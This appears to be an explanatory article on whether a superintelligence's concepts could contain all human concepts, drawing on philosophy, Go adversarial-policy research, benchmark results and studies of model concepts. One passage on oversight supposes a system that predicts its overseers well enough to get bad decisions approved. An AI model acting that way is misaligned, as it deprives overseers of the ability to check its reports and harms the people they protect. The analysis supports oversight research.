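# Cognitive asymmetry between humans and a superintelligence that contains human cognition

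## The idea of a mind that contains the human mind

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, most often a computer system, that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Some writers also expect it to have every concept that humans have, from the square root of two to the difference between teasing someone and insulting them. They expect it to have other concepts too, which would let it think things that no human can.

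The two halves of this idea need separate support, since either could be true without the other. A machine might hold every human concept and nothing more, or it might have strange concepts of its own and still fail to understand what people mean by embarrassment. If both halves are true, the people who must check or challenge the system's decisions can follow only some of its reasoning, while it can follow all of theirs. Nobody has built such a system, so the claim is a conjecture, and evidence about the AI models of 2026 bears on it only indirectly.

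### Superintelligence and its three forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contrasts this with a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

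Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and does not mention concepts. The word "virtually" in his definition also allows exceptions. For example, the hypothetical superintelligence in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* beats humans in 17 of 20 domains. Such a system could satisfy the definition and still lack whatever human concepts matter in the other three. The claim that a superintelligence would contain human cognition therefore goes beyond the definition and needs further argument.

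Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions in full. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

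Speed alone adds no concepts. A copy of a human mind running a million times faster would do a century of thinking in under an hour, but a human with enough time could have had each of its thoughts. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this "weak superhumanity" and imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." Combining many minds does not obviously add concepts either. An aircraft manufacturer knows more about its aircraft than any one engineer does, yet each piece of that knowledge can be known by some engineer.

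*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes quality superintelligence as able to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". This description allows for thoughts beyond human reach, but it does not support the claim that a superintelligence contains the human mind.

The line between speed and quality is less clear than the dog example suggests. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out that more time to think usually produces better decisions, and better decisions look like more intelligence. Perhaps a quality gap is only an enormous speed gap, since a person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. But that person could get the program's answer without learning the concepts it uses. Bostrom also thinks that each form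 of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. If so, even a speed superintelligence raises the question of new concepts, because it could build a quality superintelligence.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the brain as "an extremely specific and limited organ". It has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and it runs on about 20 watts inside a skull. A computer's clock can run about ten million times faster than a neuron fires. These are good reasons to expect that larger and faster minds could exist, but most of them concern size and speed, so they are weaker evidence that minds of the quality form are possible. The item closest to concepts on Bostrom's list of machine advantages is dedicated software, which could give a machine something comparable to the human visual system for subjects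 where people must rely on slow general reasoning.

### Concepts and the space they make up

A representation is an internal state that tracks some distinction in the world and helps to produce behaviour. A very simple example is the bend in a thermostat's metal strip, which increases as the room warms and switches off the heating. Dust that builds up on the casing over the winter represents nothing, because nothing in the device responds to it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same test to large language models. A structure inside a model counts as a representation if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation.

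A concept, roughly, is a representation that its owner can apply to new cases and combine with others. Someone who has the concept of debt can recognise a debt in an unfamiliar form and wonder what would happen if every creditor forgave every debtor. Having a concept is different from having a word for it. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers call both "blue" but can still see the difference. The representational space of a mind or system consists of all the distinctions it can represent and use.

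Let H be the set of concepts that humans can grasp, and M the set of concepts that the machine represents and uses. The word "can" in the first definition matters. No Roman engineer had the concept of voltage, but a Roman engineer could have learned it, so voltage was in H all along. Containment is the claim that H lies wholly inside M, or $H \subseteq M$. Strict containment adds that M holds something outside H. (Even "contain" has rival readings, since a system might use a concept itself or merely simulate somebody who uses it.)

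Pierucci and colleagues also draw H inside M, but their diagram doesn't support containment, because they define H as the part of the model's own space that people can interpret, which makes the inclusion true by definition. They are explicitly agnostic about whether a model can capture everything humans can think. They focus on the rest of M, the "xeno-representations" for which no adequate human concept exists.

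### A worked example

Suppose a nurse sorts patients by whether they have a fever and whether they have a cough. This gives four cells: both symptoms, fever only, cough only, and neither. Two patients in the same cell are identical for this sorting. A property here is any selection of cells. "Has a fever" selects two cells, "has exactly one symptom" selects a different two, and "has neither symptom" selects one. Each cell is either in the selection or out of it, so there are $2^4 = 16$ properties, including the two trivial ones that cover everybody and nobody.

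A machine sorts the same patients by fever, cough and a third yes/no attribute, C. Each of the nurse's four cells splits into a part with C and a part without it, which makes eight cells and $2^8 = 256$ properties. The machine can still express all 16 of the nurse's properties. "Has a fever", for example, is a union of two cells in the nurse's scheme and of four in the machine's. The machine's other 240 properties have no counterpart in the nurse's scheme, because each of them separates at least one pair of patients whom that scheme treats as identical.

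The machine can always work out the nurse's answer by ignoring C, but the nurse cannot always work out the machine's. If two patients both have a fever and no cough, but only one has C, any rule that uses only fever and cough must give them the same verdict. When the question is which patients have C, that rule gets one of the two wrong. If half the patients with each combination of fever and cough have C, the nurse's best rule does no better than chance.

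With $n$ attributes there are $2^{2^n}$ properties, so a fourth attribute would give the machine 65,536 while the nurse still had 16. These numbers are less significant than they look. Pierucci and colleagues count $2^N$ properties for a neural network with N possible internal states, and they stress that most are arbitrary groupings that the network neither tracks nor uses. Many of the machine's 240 extra properties are also arbitrary, such as "fever without C, or C with a cough but no fever". The arithmetic shows that concepts outside H are possible, but whether a trained system has formed any is an empirical question.

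The example also assumes the first half of the claim, because the machine starts with both of the nurse's attributes. A machine that sorted patients by cough, C and some further attribute would have just as many properties but could not reproduce the nurse's verdicts about fever.

### Missing concepts and missing facts

C could be missing from the nurse's scheme for two different reasons. Suppose C is a viral infection that shows up in a blood test, and the nurse knows what an infection is but has not seen the results. The nurse then has all eight cells in mind but does not know which of two a given patient belongs in. A phone call from the laboratory would close this informational gap.

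Now suppose the nurse has no concept of infection. The laboratory can still phone through "positive" or "negative" for each patient, and the nurse can file patients under those labels and follow the instructions that come with them. But the nurse does not know what the labels mean, cannot apply them to an untested patient, and could not have thought to ask for the test. Pierucci and colleagues draw a similar distinction between designation, being able to pick out a representation reliably, and interpretation, being able to say what it represents; this nurse is capable only of designation.

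Somebody could explain infection to the nurse, so the nurse's ignorance is only a passing difference in education. A cognitive asymmetry is a lasting difference in what two parties can represent. The physicist David Wolpert suspects that some concepts would stay out of human reach however good the teaching, but this is disputed.

A gap in speed or skill can also be mistaken for a gap in concepts. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects things that people do badly or not at all, including an example from the AI researcher François Chollet. People get much worse at planning a route through a set of points when they have to find the longest route instead of the shortest, and they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. They understand what "longest" means but lack the skill to find such a route.

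Other items are harder to classify. Programs can predict from a photograph of the retina whether a patient smokes, and can recover passwords from the sound of typing. A human specialist looking at the same photograph has the same information, and "smoker" is an ordinary human concept. But the program uses some pattern in the photograph to make its prediction. A specialist may be able to learn to see that pattern, or it may have no human counterpart. The program's success rate does not show which is true, so superhuman performance is weak evidence of a conceptual gap.

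Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun about the opposite situation, where the information is complete but the learner still cannot make full use of it. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. In the thought experiment, a surgeon cuts them in infancy and inserts a device that shuffles them into a fixed random order. Every signal still arrives, but LeCun is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does. Nobody has run this experiment, and it concerns perception more than concepts.

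### Overlap, containment or nothing in common

Two minds with different concepts can be related in three ways. They may share some concepts while each has others of its own, one may have all of the other's concepts and more, or they may share none. The third is implausible for anything like today's language models, because developers train them mainly on text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues accordingly expect a large overlap with human categories.

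It is unclear whether a superintelligence's cognition would contain human cognition or only overlap with it, and the comparison with animals supports containment less than its popularity suggests. Yampolskiy holds that humans, dolphins, elephants and mice are competent in overlapping sets of domains, and that no species' set includes all the others. For example, humans cannot learn animal "languages", just as animals cannot learn chess. If human cognition does not contain that of a mouse, it is not obvious that a superintelligence's cognition would contain that of humans.

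He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an exception, partly because he counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Human abilities are then a subset of an AGI's by definition, but this doesn't show that such an agent will exist. His stronger reason is that a computer can run any algorithm that a human uses, while humans cannot emulate some of the algorithms that computers use. Even if this is right, it shows only that an AGI could do every task that humans can. Two systems can do the same task with different concepts, as a child and a pocket calculator do when they multiply.

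LeCun agrees with Yampolskiy that human intelligence is specialised, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, only rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. On that view, even a very capable future machine would be specialised too, and its abilities would probably overlap with human abilities rather than include all of them.

### A short history

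In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) still uses this as its definition of superintelligence. Good was thinking of performance, above all the machine's ability to design better machines. Fiction dealt more directly with the gap between human concepts and those of another mind. In *Solaris*, by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, scientists study a sentient ocean and catalogue the shapes it throws up, but never find out how its thinking is organised. In Lem's *Golem XIV*, which he published in parts between 1973 and 1981, a superintelligent computer lectures to humans. Golem is closer to containing the human mind than the ocean is, because it can address humans in their own language, while the ocean shares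 almost nothing with its observers.

Four years after Vinge's paper, Bostrom asked in an online exchange whether speeding up a human brain would make it a superintelligence, and whether the same was true of a dog's. Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that speed increases only the number of problems a mind can solve in a given time, and that an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, then defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) instead compares humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. This comparison concerns power, and Carlsmith finds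 this style of argument suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chae (2026), in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, uses primates to argue that superintelligence would differ from human intelligence in kind, though the physical model he builds on this is speculative. Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) lists possible kinds of mind, including hive minds and minds that can imagine a mind greater than themselves, and in 2020 he described human abilities as a subset of what an AGI could do.

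## Senses in which a system could contain human cognition

The word "contain" is loose enough to cover at least five claims about an AI system:

- Capability: the system does every cognitive task at least as well as humans do.
- Concepts: every distinction that humans can draw has a counterpart in the system. This is the claim $H \subseteq M$.
- Simulation: the system can predict or reproduce what a person would think.
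- Computation: the system could run a program that amounts to a human mind.
- Experience: the system has the sensations and feelings that humans have.

Each claim about the sense in which a system contains human cognition needs its own evidence, but it is easy to infer one from another. For example, someone who sees a model pass a medical exam may conclude that it has the concept of illness, and then that it knows what being ill is like.

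### Capability

The capability sense is closest to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but stricter, because it allows no exceptions. It does not specify which humans the system has to match. Yampolskiy points out that very few people can do research in quantum physics, so no single person has every human ability. He suggests that an agent with all the skills of the separate AI programs of 2020 would outperform any one person on average, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. Containing human cognition presumably means matching the best person at each task, which is much harder than beating one person on average.

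Yampolskiy's argument that human abilities are a subset of an AGI's has another gap, because it concerns only what a system can learn. A system that could learn to set a broken bone may not have done so yet. To show that a task is beyond humans, he proposes estimating how fast an average person learns it and checking whether even 120 years would be enough. This might show that people are too slow for some tasks, but it is no reason to think that a fast machine has learned every skill people have.

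Go programs have outplayed the best humans for years, but research on one of them suggests that a system can do this without containing all of human skill at the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo only a little. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a fast home computer.

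People can use the same trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's game records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anybody.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, and attackers beat all three. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training games, but a retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat the attackers it had met, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender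 searched 512 positions per move. Finally, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, but the ring attack still worked. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other Go programs with the same weakness.

So a program can be superhuman on average and worse than a beginner in a small class of positions, and anyone making a claim about its capability has to specify which of the two they mean. The result is limited evidence about superintelligence, because these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves and cannot read an article about their own weakness, as a superintelligence presumably could.

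General-purpose models are a better test. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. (The 100% belongs to people collectively. The baseline for each level counts only the players who finished it.)

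By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the same model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. The low score was partly due to the test setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3% with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material.

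The gap closed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score may be the fairer comparison with humans, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

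Humans therefore lost a very large lead on this test within six months, so present failures are weak evidence about what a future system will lack. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is also unclear how far this skill carries over to other puzzles. Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model.

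In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to tests of this kind for a different reason, which is that they require a machine to behave like a human. His team measured how well models find the pattern behind a sequence and predict what comes next, and some newer models did worse than older ones. He suspects that developers tune their models for human-style tests. A high score on human tasks is therefore weak evidence about the rest of M, though this doesn't count against containment, which is a claim about human abilities.

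*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) aims to cover human ability more evenly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten equally weighted domains from the psychology of intelligence testing: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

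Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores matter less now than how the test adds them up. A system that scores 90% could be slightly weak everywhere or could completely lack one human ability. Even 100% would fall short of containment, because it means matching a well-educated adult, who is rarely the best human at anything. Newer models are still uneven in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on one index of knowledge and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The index does not show how people would do.

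### Concepts

Suppose a person can tell whether a remark is an insult. Let $h(x)$ be the person's verdict on a remark $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the internal state that the remark produces in the system. The system has a counterpart for the human distinction if some rule $g$ recovers the verdict from the state:

$$h(x) = g(r(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

In the example of the nurse and the machine, $g$ simply ignores the third attribute.

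This condition is too weak by itself. A video camera records almost everything a person beside it could see, so for most visual distinctions some very complicated $g$ would recover the human verdict from the recording, even though the camera has no concept of, say, a waltz. The system must also use the distinction, which is why the definition of a representation requires it to help produce behaviour. In practice, researchers look for a simple $g$, often a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units, and may then alter that activity to see whether the system's behaviour changes.

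KataGo is a good case for this test. It receives the position of every stone, so its input contains the information about the ring. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which human amateurs easily learn. But Wang and colleagues had earlier compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two boards, so something in KataGo registers the difference.

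KataGo can't apply the distinction to new cases. Programs that learned to resist one ring attack still lost to rings of another size or with other stones inside them, although humans find all of these about equally easy to defend against. If having a concept means being able to apply it to unfamiliar examples, KataGo doesn't have this one, even though it plays better Go than anyone who does.

Language models do better with everyday concepts. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects and worked out 66 dimensions that would account for the answers. People could name many of these dimensions, such as whether a thing is an animal or a food.

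Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a similar match between models and people for broad categories, but a much weaker one within them. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and the models tracked such differences only weakly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed well on qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, less on what a thing looks, smells or feels like, and least on which parts of the body people use to act on it. Models also trained on images came closer to humans on the visual ratings, so training on more kinds of data may close some of the gaps.

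These studies are better evidence of overlap than of containment. Average agreement can be high even if some human concepts have no counterpart in the model, and the researchers chose the words and objects in advance. A list of 1,854 objects, for example, would not test whether a model distinguishes teasing from insulting. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier. Models tend to become more alike as they improve, but this does not show that they agree more with people.

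### Simulation

A system might predict what people will think without thinking that way itself. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, published in *Nature*, describes the most ambitious attempt so far, a model called Centaur. Binz and colleagues (2025) took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. Each record describes in plain English what a participant saw and did, and Centaur's task is to predict the participant's next choice.

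Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama model did, and in nearly every experiment better than the specialised mathematical models psychologists had built for the same tasks. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option gambling game, or gave it a kind of logic problem that was not in its training data. Its internal states also predicted brain scans of people doing such tasks better than Llama's did, although it had never trained on brain data.

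Jeffrey Bowers and other critics tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. Most people can repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. It also produced reaction times of about a millisecond, far too fast for human nerves. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions. In one version, they told Centaur to always press the same key, which any person would find easy. Centaur often still predicted the choices in the original experiment, as if it had learned regularities in the data and made little use of the instructions.

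These criticisms matter less to someone who only wants to predict choices in familiar experiments, although Centaur's shortcuts will probably fail in unfamiliar ones. If the aim is to reproduce human thought, a memory for 256 digits is a serious fault, because forgetting is part of how people think. A system that contains human cognition in this sense must reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes, so greater capability does not automatically bring it closer.

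The same person may choose differently when asked the same question twice, so even a very good model of a person could often predict only the probability of each choice.

### Computation

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything a clerk could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* also sets out a physical version, on which a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can. The argument assumes that quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. Nobody can prove either thesis, because each ties an informal idea to an exact definition, but the evidence for both is good.

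If the physical thesis is true and the brain is a physical system, some program reproduces everything a brain does with the signals it receives. Any general-purpose computer could run that program if it had enough memory and time. In this sense, an ordinary laptop contains a human mind even before anyone installs software on it.

By this standard, human minds also contain a superintelligence, since a patient person could work through its program on paper. A standard that ignores time and memory therefore cannot describe an asymmetry, because it is true of both sides. Yampolskiy's denial that humans can emulate every algorithm is correct only if time and memory count. If they do, containment depends on speed and resources, and most computers no longer contain a human mind.

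### Experience

Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats navigate by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down, but Nagel thought this only shows what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Zoologists know far more about echolocation than any bat does, but they don't have the bat's experience.

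A superintelligence might understand human pain the way a doctor who has never had a migraine understands migraines. The doctor has the concept and uses it well without feeling the pain. A superintelligence could know which injuries hurt most, how much a given drug will help, and what people say when the drug wears off.

Whether representing a feeling could ever include having it seems to depend on what consciousness is, but two main theories both imply that a system can represent pain without feeling it. Functionalists think that pain is whatever state is caused by damage and makes a creature pull away, protect the injury and want it to stop. A system's representation of somebody else's pain doesn't play that role, because it helps the system predict a patient's behaviour but doesn't make the system protect anything. On the opposing view, which John Searle defended by pointing out that a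 simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, no program produces pain just by running.

A functionalist should say that a complete simulation of a person in pain contains somebody who is suffering, because every state would play its usual role inside the simulation. Searle would deny this, and no experiment has settled the question. Some human concepts may also require the experience itself. A person blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, but philosophers dispute whether that person has the concept of orange or only knows facts about it. If experience is necessary, a system that feels nothing would lack part of H, however well it performed.

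### How the senses come apart

KataGo is superhuman at Go but lacks a concept that beginners learn. Conversely, a chess commentator may have every concept that a grandmaster uses and still lose to one. Shared concepts don't guarantee good predictions either, since twins who grew up together can still surprise each other. A supermarket's stock program may predict that shoppers will want flowers in mid-February without having any concept of romance. A newborn feels cold and hunger but has hardly any of an adult's abilities or concepts.

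Two of the links are closer than these examples suggest. A system that could reproduce any person's thinking exactly, and fast enough, would also have that person's abilities, because it could run the simulation and report the answer. Centaur is far from this, since it predicts choices within experiments that other people designed. And a system that can do every cognitive task can follow a list of instructions, so with unlimited time and memory it can run any program. This second link mainly reflects how little the computation sense requires.

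### Thought as a social practice

All five senses assume that one system could hold human thought. A tradition that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein questions this. He argued that words have meaning because of "language games", the shared activities in which people use words and correct each other's use of them. For example, saying "I promise" binds the speaker because other people can complain if the speaker breaks the promise, demand an explanation and be less trusting next time. It is hard to see how a single head or computer could contain all of that.

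Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this idea to language models. He argues that only people enforce standards of correctness and answer for the consequences, and that a model's output has only the standing people give it. A more capable model would not change this, in his view, because what matters is the model's position in a practice, which no level of skill can confer. He takes seriously the evidence that models can sometimes predict their own behaviour or, unreliably, notice when researchers have inserted a concept into their internal activity. But he replies that a report about oneself becomes a commitment only if others can challenge it and the speaker bears the consequences. He accepts that no behaviour could satisfy this criterion and says he intended this.

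The objection works well against the idea that a system could contain promising or testifying, but less well against the claim about concepts. Someone can grasp a norm without being subject to it. A historian can understand a medieval oath of loyalty, recognise when a vassal has broken one and explain what would happen next, even though nobody today can be bound by such an oath. And if dependence on other people ruled out having a concept, individual humans would lack most of theirs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference.

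Fenoglio could reply that Putnam belongs to the community that gives the word its meaning and a machine does not. This seems right about current systems, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place. He rules out only inferring membership from performance. His argument also raises a difficulty for containment that has little to do with membership. People keep changing what counts as a fair punishment or a reasonable excuse, so a system that contained these concepts would have to keep updating them, and would gradually fall out of date if it lost contact with people.

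### Which senses matter for oversight

The computation sense is useless to an overseer, the person or institution that must judge what an AI system does, because it applies to almost every computer. Experience matters a great deal for how people ought to treat a system, but it does not determine whether anybody can check the system's answers.

Capability matters because the overseer has to know where the system is reliable. An overseer could not have foreseen the ring attack from KataGo's record against professionals, because professionals did not play that way. An average score is an especially poor guide to reliability when someone else can choose the cases.

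The concept sense matters because a system that lacks a human concept can interpret an instruction differently from the person who gave it. Suppose a hospital tells a system to prevent unnecessary suffering, and the system's closest concept to "suffering" is the number of complaints patients make. The system and the hospital would agree about most patients, but not about those who suffer without complaining. The hospital might not notice for years, because it rarely hears from those patients.

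Simulation affects the overseer more directly, because a system that can predict people can also predict the people who check it. This could help it explain its decisions clearly or get bad ones approved. The worst case would be a system that predicts the hospital's staff well but poorly understands what they mean by suffering. It could predict which reports the staff would accept, while patients who never complain went on suffering.

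## Whether there are thoughts humans cannot have

Strict containment requires that some concepts be beyond human grasp and that the superintelligence hold at least one of them. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether such concepts exist. Some of their best-known arguments, if sound, would limit the superintelligence as well.

### Four grades of limit

H is the set of concepts that humans can grasp, so its size depends on what "can" allows. Limits on human thought come in at least four grades:

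- Unreachable in principle: no human could ever acquire the concept, whatever teaching, tools or collaborators they had.
- Reachable only with aids: people can work with the concept by using notation, instruments or computers, but not with an unaided brain.
- Too long for one life: somebody can grasp each part, but nobody lives long enough to go through all the parts.
- Reachable by a few experts: some people can grasp the concept after years of training, but most never will.

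Only a concept that is unreachable in principle lies outside H, but the other limits still matter to an overseer. If a hospital committee has a week to approve a system, it helps little that ten specialists could understand it by 2040.

### The argument from biology

The usual argument for unreachable concepts has three premises:

1. Every other species has a limited range of concepts.
2. Human brains have the same kind of origin as other brains.
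3. Nothing guarantees that a brain with this origin can grasp every part of reality.

The standard vocabulary for this question comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are real.

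Closure differs from ordinary ignorance in that the limit must come from the mind itself, hold in principle and be complete. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody on Earth can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe. This is not closure, because the obstacle is people's location, and any alien in the same place would face it too.

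The first premise is hard to dispute, since no dog will ever understand prime numbers. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, notes that a single-celled paramecium cannot answer questions about physics and also lacks the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether humans lack something just as basic.

He also turns the first premise into a statistical argument, using a rule that Laplace proposed for predicting the next case from past ones. If all of $n$ past cases had some feature, the probability that the next case has it is

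$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If a billion other species have all lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully, the rule gives humans about one chance in a billion of having them. Wolpert admits that this is crude, but a more serious problem is that humans are clearly not a typical species when it comes to thinking. No other species can do algebra, so the same rule would have given humans the same tiny chance of being able to do it.

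Wolpert supports the second premise by arguing that a brain uses more energy, gram for gram, than almost any other organ, so natural selection should have given humans little more brainpower than they needed to survive on the African savanna. But humans went on to discover general relativity. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. The aliens are wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

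Wolpert replies that the gap between avoiding lions and doing physics may look large only because people cannot see what lies beyond physics. Writing, mathematics and computers have greatly extended the abilities humans started with, but they may not have added any of a wholly new kind. This might be true, but it is hard to think of a test for it.

The third premise is McGinn's main contribution. He describes a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea a copy of something the mind has perceived. This mind could never form the idea of an atom, because it cannot perceive one, so it could not understand why ice melts. It might still notice that melting needs an explanation, and remain puzzled forever. Human minds are less restricted, but McGinn argues that they must work by some principles. The claim that those principles are enough for every problem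 people can pose needs its own defence.

However, a mind can be constrained without being closed to any thought. A chess knight moves only in an L-shape, yet it can reach every square on the board, while a bishop, which moves only diagonally, can never reach half of them. The fixed structure of human brains does not by itself show which piece they resemble. Vlerick (2017) warns in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that people often infer closure from biological constraint without good reason.

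The three premises therefore make it plausible that some concepts are unreachable in principle, but they do not establish that there are any.

### Bounded minds in general

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) defended a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He called a mind "epistemically bounded" if significant constraints limit the beliefs it can have. In his view, every finite cognitive system has some built-in structure that limits what it can represent. He concluded that there must be thoughts humans are not equipped to think, and he dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent.

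Fodor's argument also applies to a superintelligence, which is a finite system with a structure. If he is right, there are thoughts that it cannot think. His argument gives no reason to expect that it could think a wider range of thoughts than humans can, or that its range would include all human thoughts.

*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) lists several sources of boundedness besides a missing concept. One concerns abduction, the process of coming up with hypotheses. A person might never think of a certain hypothesis but understand it immediately when somebody else suggests it. A machine could have many ideas that no human would ever have come up with, and all of them could still lie inside H.

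One objection to Fodor is that people can acquire concepts by deferring to experts or instruments, as Putnam did with elms. If people can always borrow concepts this way, the structure of their brains doesn't limit which concepts they can have. But somebody has to have a concept before others can borrow it. If only the machine has it, people who defer to the machine can use its labels but not its concept, like the nurse who had never heard of infection.

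### Consciousness as a test case

McGinn offers the explanation of consciousness as an example of something humans are closed to. He assumes that some natural property of the brain produces conscious experience, because the alternative is a miracle. Introspection can't reveal this property, since it shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on neurons. He thinks studying the brain won't reveal it either.

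He also argues that a complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that part of the theory, humans would have to understand what the experience is like. They cannot, so it seems that they cannot have the complete theory.

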